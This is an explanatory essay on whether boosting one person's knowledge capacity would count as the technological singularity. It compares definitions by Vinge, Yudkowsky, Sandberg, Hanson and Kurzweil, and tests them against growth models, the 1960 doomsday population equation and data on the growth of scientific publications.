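# Whether raising one person's knowledge capacity would count as the singularity

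## What the question asks and why the word is disputed

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which technology, or the minds that produce it, would be beyond what people today can match or follow. Writers use the term for different events: a period of extremely fast technological change, the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human, or a chain of improvements in intelligence in which each leads to the next. Most expect machines to cause it, but Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term, also thought people might reach it by increasing their own mental abilities.

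Suppose a chemist receives a brain implant that nobody else has, and within a month she masters nine more sciences, each to the standard of a working specialist. She forgets none of it and can use all ten fields on one problem. Whether this counts as the singularity depends on what the word means. If it means faster invention, the singularity has not happened, because the world's pace of invention has not changed. If it means progress that other people cannot understand, the answer depends on whether her colleagues can follow her papers. If it means superhuman intelligence, people would disagree, because she knows more than any person ever has, but some would consider that only a very good education. If it means that each enhancement leads to a better one, the answer depends on whether she can design a better implant for the next person.

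### Three founding texts

In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) quotes the passage as one of two early examples of the idea. Ulam was describing the pace of change and its effect on human life, and he mentioned no new kind of mind.

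Sandberg's other example comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

Vinge connected the word "singularity" with the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways this might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks might do so; links between computers and their users might become so intimate that the users could reasonably be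 counted as superhumanly intelligent; or biology might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The last two begin with people, so the chemist with the implant falls within the subject as its best-known author described it.

Sandberg credits Vinge's 1993 essay with coining the term, but Vinge said the earliest use he knew of was von Neumann's. Vinge used the word by analogy with general relativity, the physics of gravity, which he supposed had taken it from mathematics. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. In the slides for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and in physics a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to predict. He did not claim that anything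 becomes infinite. In the same slides, he included Ulam's notion of incomprehensibly rapid progress for comparison with his own, and offered the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom as perhaps the closest analogy.

### Intelligence amplification and knowledge capacity

Intelligence amplification, or IA, means raising what a human can do intellectually through tools, brain interfaces or biology. The idea predates Vinge's essay and grew out of early work on computing and control. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, argued for it in 1956. He treated intelligence as the ability to select a right answer from a great many candidates, and reasoned that a device could multiply this ability much as an engine multiplies the force of a muscle. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people would set the goals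 and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded his own working day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system. An improvement in any of these could widen the range of problems the person could understand and solve.

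None of the proposals by Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart required changing the brain itself. Fiction writers imagined such changes early. The first story Vinge knew of in which a link between computer and brain amplifies intelligence was Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962). The hero of Vinge's own "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence.

The chemist has gained knowledge capacity, which is narrower than general intelligence. It is how much a person can learn, retain and apply to a problem. A person could gain any one of these abilities without the others. If becoming a specialist in one science takes ten years, ten sciences would take a hundred, longer than any career. Learning ten times faster would cut that to ten years, but a person who still forgot at the ordinary rate would lose much of the early fields while studying the later ones. Better retention would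 solve that problem but would not by itself produce discoveries. To make discoveries, she also has to notice, for example, that a result in immunology answers a question in geology, and hold enough of both in mind at once to work out the answer. This ability to apply knowledge is the closest of the three to what people ordinarily call intelligence.

Writers who speak of "knowing more" or "being smarter" seldom say which part of knowledge capacity they mean. A printed encyclopaedia, in a sense, extends storage but not the other two parts. Good's argument, applied to people, depends on their getting better at using knowledge, because designing a better mind takes more than remembering existing designs.

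### Four definitions

Four definitions cover most of what writers have meant by "the singularity." Under the rate definition, it occurs when technological change, measured in the world, passes some speed. Under the keep-up definition, it occurs when change is faster than a specified kind of person can follow. Under the capacity definition, it occurs when there are thinkers whose intelligence exceeds the human level. Under the feedback definition, it occurs when each gain in intelligence brings about further gains that do not die away, a process Good called an intelligence explosion.

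The keep-up and capacity definitions are incomplete until someone specifies the person against whom "too fast to follow" or "superhuman" is measured. That person could be an average unaided human of today, the best living specialist, or a typical future person with an implant. Change that is much too fast for the average human of today might be easy for the future person to follow.

This list draws on two earlier attempts to sort out the word's meanings. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence and himself an advocate of the intelligence explosion, divided the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows curves smooth enough to date inventions in advance.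 The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and so produce a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, since predicting a superior mind would take an equal one. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that minds smarter than the smartest humans would use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that this process would run away very fast. Yudkowsky illustrated the loop with humans, suggesting that people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their augmented intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces.

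Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's steady growth in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. Making any prediction past that point contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, and assuming that growth will stay on its old curve contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. Anyone who affirms "the singularity" without saying which version they mean may therefore be affirming claims that cannot all be true.

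Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature and also saw three main groups among them: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The four definitions below regroup both schemes.

| Definition | Yudkowsky's school | Sandberg's meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Accelerating Change | accelerating change; self-improving technology; inflexion point; infinite progress |
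| Keep-up | Event Horizon, for its claim about prediction | prediction horizon |
| Capacity | Event Horizon, for its claim about smarter minds | emergence of superintelligence; phase transition, where new minds succeed humanity |
| Feedback | Intelligence Explosion | intelligence explosion |

The main departure from Yudkowsky is to split the Event Horizon school into two parts. The school joins a cause, the smarter mind, to an effect, a future that others cannot foresee. The cause might occur without the effect. The chemist's mind, for example, could surpass everyone's while her neighbours still understood the world perfectly well. Keeping up also involves more than prediction, since a person may fail to foresee an invention and still understand it easily once it exists.

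Some of Sandberg's meanings fit less neatly. Self-improving technology is a feedback loop in which better tools speed up the making of new ones. It belongs with the rate definition because it explains a high rate of change without requiring better minds. The inflexion point is when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Infinite progress means that some quantity reaches infinity in a finite time, which few if any people defend as a literal forecast. A phase transition can also mean a new level of organisation, such as a society becoming a kind of single organism, which concerns groups more than individuals. In the complexity disaster, growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability until a crisis comes. The table leaves it out because it is a theory of how growth would break down.

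Sandberg also distinguished between a local singularity, in which a single entity or small group leaps in capability, and a global one, in which the whole economy changes. The chemist's leap is local because the example involves only one person. It would count as a singularity in the global sense only if what she did next changed the whole economy.

### Four test cases

Four cases are enough to show how the definitions differ. The specialist team is a group of people of ordinary capacity who each know a small part of a subject and together know more than any one of them could. The assisted researcher is a person of ordinary capacity who works with a capable AI system. The tenfold learner is a hypothetical person whose own brain learns and retains ten times as much as the best mind today; the chemist is a similar case. The self-improving line is a succession of enhanced people who each design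 a better enhancement for their successors.

The cases differ in where the knowledge is held. In the team it is spread across many people, for the assisted researcher much of it is in a machine, and in the tenfold learner all of it is in one brain. The self-improving line also raises the question of whether a gain is passed on. The tenfold learner's description doesn't mention use, the third part of knowledge capacity, and several disputes about such a person depend on what one assumes about it.

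Specialist teams have existed for as long as workshops and universities, but they are included here because at least one argument about the word relies on them. In one of the posts collected from an online discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan argued that firms already produce things no single mind can grasp, such as the Boeing 747. He credited language, money, writing and law with making such organisations possible. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments went, the singularity had already happened, or was still going on. He thought direct links between brains would transform the lives of individuals but change rather little above the level of the individual.

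### The 1998 discussion

Sullivan's post was part of an attempt to clarify Vinge's idea. The economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that no single point was examined critically. As Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he tried to remedy this by inviting 34 people to comment on the concept, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

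The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, distinguished at least three meanings of "singularity". Verticality was a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast, Superintelligence was the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence, and Unpredictability was a point beyond which people can foresee next to nothing. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no singularity, or there would have been one but Vinge was mistaken about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth clearing up so that people did not talk past each other.

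Bostrom also described a world with mature nanotechnology, the ability to build things to order from molecules, but without superintelligence. He expected progress there to be very fast by the standards of the day, but he would not have called it a singularity. Vinge agreed. He saw verticality as only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, and he thought the tools and design problems would grow so complex without better minds that progress as a whole would level off. Bostrom's world might well qualify as a singularity under the rate definition, but both men withheld the word, and neither needed to dispute any measurement of progress to do so.

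Vinge reduced his view to two points. The creation of superhuman intelligence seems plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would lead to progress that is qualitatively less understandable than past advances. He repeated these points in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, and stressed that they leave the form of the world afterwards entirely open. The change might be abrupt (a "hard takeoff") or gradual (a "soft takeoff"). Vinge still considered IA a possible mechanism. He thought it might develop slowly and then explosively, and could emerge without the public noticing, from research that did not seem relevant. He ranked IA joint third among the outcomes by likelihood, behind an abrupt takeoff in finely distributed computer systems and no singularity at all.

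Hanson gave up the same day, writing that he had wrongly assumed Vinge had in mind a concept specific enough to keep a discussion focused. By "singularity", he wrote, Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but in Hanson's view he neither defended them nor made them part of the concept. This is a little hard on Vinge, whose second point does make a claim that could turn out false. It would be false if superhuman minds produced a great deal of progress that ordinary people understood as well as they understand today's. But Hanson was right that the two points specify neither a speed nor a threshold for "superhuman", and we would need both to decide about the chemist.

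The word is still ambiguous. *Technological singularity* (Sheposh, 2024), a reference article, defines the singularity by accelerating growth that overwhelms human civilisation and treats computers more intelligent than humans as a variation. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, lists several meanings and gives most attention to the intelligence explosion.

### Two tests of a definition

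One test this history suggests is to restate a claim without the word "singularity" and see what factual disagreement remains. Hanson did this early in the open debate. *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) argued that most thoughtful people would grant that over a billion years superhuman machines may well appear and make a world that is very hard for us to picture. Restated this way, the disagreement was about timing, because Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years of their arrival.

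Hanson then tried to explain in plain terms why anyone should expect such speed. He read Vinge as claiming that progress goes faster when the processors involved run faster. He objected that rates of progress had risen greatly over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the speed of the human brain stayed the same. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, another participant, replied that many factors affect progress, and that computing power might matter only above some threshold. Hanson answered that even if total computing power came to govern growth, the result might be a doubling every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Neither convinced the other, but they were now arguing about growth rates and thresholds, questions that evidence can inform.

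By this test, if two observers agree on what the chemist has learned, what she discovers, who can follow her and whether she can improve the implant, but differ over whether to say "singularity", their disagreement is verbal in Bostrom's sense. If one expects her to produce a better implant within a year and the other expects her to fail, they disagree about the world, and would do so even if the word had never existed. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took a similar precaution when they wrote about superhuman AI. Muehlhauser (2012) begins by setting out several claims that people associate with "singularity" but that the two do not mean to defend.

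The other test comes from Yudkowsky, who complained that many definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. His example was an old Extropian FAQ that defined the singularity as the inflexion point, the time when technological development is fastest. Yudkowsky wanted to know what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it. He had made a similar demand in a 1998 exchange that Hanson quoted, saying that debate required somebody to develop Vinge's statements into a specific model with assumptions one could challenge.

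This requirement is too strict for definitions in general, since nobody expects the definition of a kilogram to have consequences for history. But people use the word "singularity" to announce that something momentous will follow, and a definition that doesn't support that inference gives them no grounds for the announcement. One could stipulate that the singularity occurs when a single person masters ten sciences. The chemist would meet that definition at once, but we would learn nothing about what happens next. One could instead claim that a person who masters ten sciences will make discoveries that no team of ten specialists could make. That claim has a premise and a conclusion, and either could prove false.

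## Definitions by the rate of technological change

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, is the best-known advocate of the rate definition, which ties the singularity to the speed of technological change. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* helped popularize the term (Fortune, 2026). It forecast human-level AI around 2029, followed by acceleration until people and computers essentially merge around 2045.

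Kurzweil had explained his reasoning three years earlier in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a dialogue with the transhumanist writer Max More. More distinguished a "wall", a singularity beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, from a "surge", in which progress transforms the human condition within a historically brief period but need not come anywhere near infinite speed. Kurzweil forecast a surge. He thought that a wall implied infinite change, whereas a surge only looks infinite to someone who cannot follow it.

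Kurzweil did not say how fast a surge in technology has to be to count as the singularity. He chose 2045 by estimating when several trends, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, computing and the study of the brain, would mature together. To mark progress, he compared computers with brains. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. The speed of change on those dates is not special in itself, and the milestones matter only because they compare machines with minds, as the capacity definition does.

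In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, describes a similar curve in calmer terms. He expects technological progress to keep accelerating and people to keep adapting, so that each wonder soon becomes routine. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". Yet he opens the essay by saying that humanity is already past the event horizon, the physics term for a black hole's boundary. A smooth exponential has no such boundary, and if the curve looks the same from every point, people in 1925 could have said the same thing.

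### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every period. At 2 per cent a year, it doubles about every 35 years, whatever its starting size. In symbols, x(t) = x₀e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting amount and g is the growth rate. Over any period of s years, x grows by a factor of e^(gs), so any stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of any other stretch of equal length.

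Kurzweil wrote of a "knee of the curve", the point after which growth becomes explosive. The position of the knee on an exponential curve depends on the graph's vertical scale. If the vertical axis ends at 1,000, the curve seems to bend upwards shortly before it reaches 1,000. If the axis ends at 100,000, that part of the curve looks flat and the bend appears further right, about 230 years later if growth is 2 per cent a year.

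If the rate of technological change grows exponentially, it eventually passes any fixed threshold. If the singularity were defined as the first year with ten million useful inventions, steady growth would reach it on a definite date. But that threshold is arbitrary, and the growth follows the same pattern before and after it.

The simplest form of hyperbolic growth, by contrast, is x(t) = K/(T − t), where K is a constant and T is a date. The proportional growth rate is 1/(T − t), which rises as t approaches T, and each doubling takes half the time that remains. If T is 100 years away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12½, and so on. These periods add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before T. Changing the scale of the graph does not move T, because T is part of the equation.

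Kurzweil's model lies between the two. He reported that computing power for a given price doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. To explain this, he assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that people add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. These assumptions alone give ordinary exponential growth. He then assumed that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. His published formula is an exponential of time squared. Solving his assumptions exactly gives an exponential of an exponential, which grows faster still, but both remain finite at every date.

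A small change in the assumptions removes that limit. The roboticist Hans Moravec objected that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. One might halve the computation a task needs, another might double the computation a given number of circuit elements can do, and a third might double the number of elements that fit in a space. Together they give an eightfold gain. On that assumption, computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, and both become infinite at a finite date.

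Sandberg shows that a small change in a growth equation can determine whether knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. Let X be the stock of knowledge. If X grows at a rate proportional to X(1 + log X), it grows extremely fast but stays finite. If the rate is proportional to X(1 + log²X), X reaches infinity at a finite date. The two curves could look alike for much of history, so a good fit to past data cannot easily show which one applies. Kurzweil was struck by how easily the formulas produced a mathematical singularity, but he assumed that real growth would stop short of it.

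### The doomsday equation of 1960

The most famous dated prediction of hyperbolic growth is the population forecast in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in 1960. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American expert in cybernetics, wrote the paper with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Animals that cannot communicate compete for food and space, so crowding slows their population growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that people can form coalitions against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster per head.

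They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The decimal year 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, when the formula divides by zero. The typical error of the fit was about 7 per cent, and the authors put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years either way.

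The choice of day was partly a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity, but he and his coauthors did recommend controlling the population by cutting the birth rate to about half.

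The equation fit world population for longer than one might expect. According to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the population reached one billion around 1800, two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022. The doubling to two billion took roughly 127 years, and the doubling to four billion took only 47. On a hyperbola the next doubling should have taken half as long, or about 24 years, but it took 48. The equation predicts eight billion people in 2003 and sixteen billion in 2015. For the start of 2026 it predicts about 205 billion, while the real figure is about 8.3 billion.

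Writers date the failure differently because some look at population growth and others at total population. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, soon after the paper appeared. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* places the departure from hyperbolic growth in the early 1970s. According to SciTechDaily, population did not fall behind the forecast until around 1993. These accounts are compatible because population was above the curve when growth began to slow. In 1974 there were four billion people, while the equation gives about 3.5 billion, and the curve took nearly two decades to catch up.

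Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that the population boom came mainly from keeping children alive through sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them. A larger population could still invent more, but invention no longer led to more births. The birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960.

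The date at which a formula becomes infinite is therefore a poor forecast of an event. It gives the latest time by which the old pattern must have broken, and in this case the pattern broke decades earlier. The economist Javier Birchenall makes a related point about extrapolation in an October 2026 essay in *Science*, according to *Nautilus*. An observer in 200 BCE who projected the trends of the Neolithic, the age of early farming, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

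Sandberg describes the same kind of loop in a model of technology by the economist Michael Kremer. A larger population contains more talented people, who improve technology, which then supports a still larger population. Together, these effects give hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. If population stops responding to technology, the same equation for technology gives exponential growth, so falling birth rates can remove that date without stopping progress.

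### What greater capacity does to the growth of knowledge

Intelligence amplification would raise what each researcher can do without needing more researchers. A standard kind of model in growth economics can show the effect:

dA/dt = δ(cL)^λ A^φ

A is the stock of useful knowledge, and dA/dt is the amount added per year. L is the number of researchers, c is their average capacity, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier, as the microscope did in biology, while a negative φ means that they make new ones harder, because the easiest ones come first.

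In this equation, a researcher with twice the capacity counts as two ordinary researchers. This may understate the contribution of someone who can combine facts that two separate people would never bring together, but it is a reasonable starting assumption for a question about average rates. If λ is set to 1 for simplicity, the effect of doubling c depends on φ.

Suppose first that φ is exactly 1. The proportional growth rate of knowledge is then δcL, so doubling c permanently doubles it. Knowledge that used to grow 2 per cent a year would grow 4 per cent, doubling about every 17 years instead of every 35. Over a century it would increase about 55-fold instead of about sevenfold. Growth would still be exponential, with no date that stands out from the others.

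If φ is below 1, the gain in speed fades. Each further proportional gain in knowledge then takes more effort, so a steady growth rate requires the research workforce to keep growing. If the workforce grows at a rate n, the growth rate of knowledge settles at n/(1 − φ), which does not depend on c. Doubling c eventually raises the level of knowledge to 2^(1/(1−φ)) times what it would otherwise have been.

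| Value of φ | Long-run effect of doubling c |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | knowledge ends up 4 times as high |
| 0 | 2 times as high |
| −1 | 1.41 times as high |
| −2 | 1.26 times as high |

When c doubles, the growth rate of knowledge doubles immediately, then falls back toward its old rate at a pace set by the growth of the workforce. If the workforce grows 2 per cent a year, knowledge still grows a third faster than before after 35 years, and about a seventh faster after 70. Whether that counts as a singularity depends on the threshold and on whether the faster growth has to last. A permanent increase in growth would require c to keep rising, just as n has to stay above zero.

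When φ is above 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date even with a fixed workforce, and the time remaining is inversely proportional to each person's capacity, c. If 80 years remained, doubling everyone's capacity would leave 40. Read in the same way as von Foerster's equation, this result suggests that greater capacity would bring forward the date by which the model has to fail.

If λ is below 1, all three effects shrink. When λ is 0.5, doubling c has the same effect as multiplying it by 1.41 would if λ were 1.

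### One person or many

These results assume that average capacity doubles, but amplifying one person hardly changes the average. In a world with ten million researchers, giving one of them ten times the ordinary capacity has the same effect in the equation as hiring nine more people. If φ is 1, knowledge that grew 2 per cent a year now grows 2.0000018 per cent. If φ is above 1 and the date when knowledge becomes infinite was a century away, it now comes about 47 minutes sooner.

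Under the rate definition, the chemist with the implant, or the tenfold learner, would therefore not be a singularity just because of what she had learned, since the rate depends only on how knowledge affects the world. If she mastered ten sciences and told nobody, the rate of technological change would stay the same. She could still contribute to a singularity through her work. If she found a laboratory method that made every other researcher twice as productive, the rate would rise, as it would if an unamplified person had found the same method.

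The calculation already includes the specialist team, since its members count in L, and λ and δ reflect how well they work together. The team alone therefore explains the existing rate of progress but not a jump in that rate.

The assisted researcher matters more, because an AI system can reach millions of people quickly. Altman writes that scientists report being two or three times more productive than before AI. If that were true of all researchers and measured c in the equation, growth would permanently double or triple with φ at 1. With φ at −2, growth would rise only temporarily, and the long-run level of knowledge would be 26 to 44 per cent higher. Altman's figure is not enough to determine which would happen.

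### Evidence on φ

Hanson argued in his 1998 comment on Vinge that better minds had not made progress accelerate in the past. For decades, computers and better communication had made engineers much "smarter", meaning able to do more. Yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up. He wrote that the engineers' design tasks became harder as the engineers improved.

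In the equation, that points to φ below 1. The proportional growth rate of knowledge is δcL × A^(φ−1). If this rate stays the same while the engineers' combined capacity rises, A^(φ−1) must be falling as A rises, which happens only when φ is less than 1. The argument relies on progress in chips as a measure of the knowledge behind them, which is only roughly accurate, but it does not depend on the exact value of λ.

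Even on Kurzweil's data, growth in computing power seems to have responded to spending much less than his model requires. The data appear at first to contradict Hanson because they show the doubling time of computing power falling from three years to one over a century, which is a threefold increase in the growth rate. In Kurzweil's model φ is 1, so that increase would need only a threefold increase in spending on computing. But in the dialogue, More and Kurzweil assume that computing was already receiving about a trillion dollars a year by 2002, and spending early in the twentieth century must have been far less than a third of that.

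Hanson's other evidence was that average IQ scores had risen greatly but at a steady rate over the previous century, as people found better ways to think and teach. This bears less directly on φ, because it concerns growth in c. It shows that gains in measured ability did not speed up further gains, but it does not rule out that a much larger gain would.

He attributed both findings to people's tendency to make the easy and valuable improvements first. Schools teach the most useful concepts early, so further years of schooling add less to productivity. Factory workers improve quickly when a job is new and slowly later. Making a mind faster or smarter once therefore lowers the cost of some kinds of production only once. World output jumps, but the jump doesn't make it grow faster afterwards.

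Sandberg cites an even more pessimistic pattern, Rescher's law, under which the total number of first-rate scientific findings is proportional to the logarithm of cumulative investment in research. Each doubling of that investment adds the same number of findings, so exponentially growing investment produces them at only a constant pace. Lesser findings may still increase in step with investment, and some could matter a great deal to technology.

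### Whether the pattern could change

All this evidence comes from the past, and φ need not stay fixed. Sandberg reports that Hanson could describe two million years of world output with three periods of roughly steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. Each change of period raised the growth rate more than a hundredfold, and no single constant φ produces such steps. An equally large step from today would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days.

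But the record contains only two such steps, which is very little to base a forecast on, and it does not show that greater individual ability caused either of them. Growth was also roughly constant within each period, so Hanson's data do not support the common claim that innovation has been accelerating recently.

A more specific reason to expect change is that machines could do part of the research. In a fuller version of the model, Sandberg adds capital, meaning equipment bought with part of the economy's output. Discovery then depends on knowledge with exponent θ (theta), capital with exponent β (beta), and labour. Capital grows along with knowledge because richer economies can afford more equipment. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date whenever θ + β exceeds 1, even if the population is fixed. For example, if θ is 0.4 and β is 0.7, knowledge and capital together produce this result,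 though neither could alone.

The best reply to Hanson on behalf of the assisted researcher is that an assistant that runs on computers can grow with the economy, whereas a one-off improvement in a person's brain raises c only once. Altman relies on this kind of growth when he describes AI revenues paying for more computing infrastructure, and robots that might one day build more robots, chip factories and data centres. It remains unclear how large β is, that is, how much additional equipment adds to discovery when the number of human researchers stays the same. In the decades before Hanson wrote, computers and communications equipment multiplied without speeding up Moore's law, which suggests that β was too small then. AI that can do the researcher's own work might increase it.

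In his dialogue with Kurzweil, More argued that invention may accelerate while its effects arrive slowly, because firms and habits take time to change. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s. Kurzweil replied that adoption times were shortening too. If More was right about the lag, two people could date the same singularity decades apart if one measured the rate of change by inventions and the other by economic output.

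Counting major turning points in history has not settled whether change is speeding up or slowing down. Theodore Modis, an analyst of growth curves, compiled a list of them and found that an S-shaped curve fit best, with the present near its midpoint, so change would soon begin to slow. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of fundamental change was doubling every decade. The result depends heavily on what the compiler counts as a turning point, since recent ones are easier to remember and to divide into smaller steps. D. J. LePoire looked only at physics, estimating when each branch had produced its main results. His curve for the whole field centred on 1925, which would mean that physics progressed fastest a century ago.

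The scientists' reports Altman mentions are more recent, but they describe how much individuals think they get done. Under the rate definition, someone would have to find the same increase in discoveries or in what people make from them. A researcher who writes three times as many papers has not sped up technology if each paper is a third as useful.

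## Definitions by whether people can keep up

Unlike the rate definition, which requires only a measurement of the world, the keep-up definition also requires a reference person, because the date of the singularity depends on that person's ability to follow progress.

In *The Singularity is Dead, Long Live The Singularity*, the blogger Ben Wheatley (2016) defines the singularity as a "date after which the average human cannot keep up with the rate of progress". He doesn't believe that any real process becomes infinite, and he thinks this date has already passed. As evidence, he lists about two dozen developments, more than half of them from the 2010s, and asks how many people had kept track of them. Examples include a £4 computer that does arithmetic faster than all of humanity, software updates that give older cars an autopilot overnight, and 3D-printed ovaries that let infertile mice give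 birth.

This list is better evidence that people miss developments than that they cannot understand them. Someone who had never heard of the mice can understand the news from one sentence. To show that people cannot keep up, Wheatley would need examples of developments that they fail to understand even when they try.

Alexander Chislenko had reached a similar conclusion in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised. He wrote that nobody had an adequate model of how civilisation was changing, and that most people had never tried to form one. For them, he thought, the singularity had already arrived, and the future would look about as confusing as the present. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that people can never reach. A horizon lies in a different place for each observer and recedes as they approach it.

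In the same discussion, Damien Sullivan said that progress looks bewildering to anyone who imagines watching it while standing still. He found it implausible that even the people at the cutting edge would be unable to follow the changes, since they cause them and keep revising their ideas. As long as humans make the discoveries, somebody usually understands each one, although nobody understands them all. If machines made discoveries unaided, there would be no assurance that anyone understood them.

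### An inequality for keeping up

Let K be the stock of knowledge and g its yearly growth rate, so that gK is the new knowledge added each year. Let a be the amount that the reference person can absorb in a year. That person keeps up as long as

a ≥ gK

If K grows exponentially, gK does too, while the absorption of an unamplified person stays roughly constant. However large a is, gK eventually overtakes it. If the stock today is K₀, the number of years left is

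t = ln(a/(gK₀)) / ln(1 + g)

Multiplying a by a factor c postpones failure by ln(c)/ln(1 + g) years. This delay depends only on the gain c and the growth rate g, not on the starting values of a and K, so we can calculate it without knowing how much anyone can learn.

The growth in the number of scientific publications gives a rough value for g. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four bibliographic databases, the longest of which reaches back to the seventeenth century. They found that the cumulative total of publications, which corresponds to K, grew 4.10 per cent a year over the whole period. At that rate, a tenfold gain in absorption would offset about 57 years of growth. Since 1952 the total has grown faster, at 5.08 per cent a year, and the same gain would offset about 46 years.

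More recent growth may be faster still. According to *The strain on scientific publishing* (2023), two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, indexed about 47 per cent more articles in 2022 than in 2016. That is about 6.6 per cent a year, though six years is a short period for projecting a trend.

| Publications counted | Growth per year | Delay from doubling absorption | Delay from a tenfold gain |
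|---|---|---|---|
| All, over the whole record | 4.10% | 17 years | 57 years |
| All, since 1952 | 5.08% | 14 years | 46 years |
| Life sciences, post-war | 4.79% | 15 years | 49 years |
| Physical and technical sciences, post-war | 5.51% | 13 years | 43 years |
| Indexed articles, 2016 to 2022 | about 6.6% | 11 years | 36 years |

Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in measuring the growth of science, expected it to level off because people and money are limited. The yearly addition to knowledge would then shrink, and people who had fallen behind could catch up. Bornmann and colleagues found that a single exponential curve fitted the data for all publications better than a single S-shaped curve, and they saw no levelling off after 1952.

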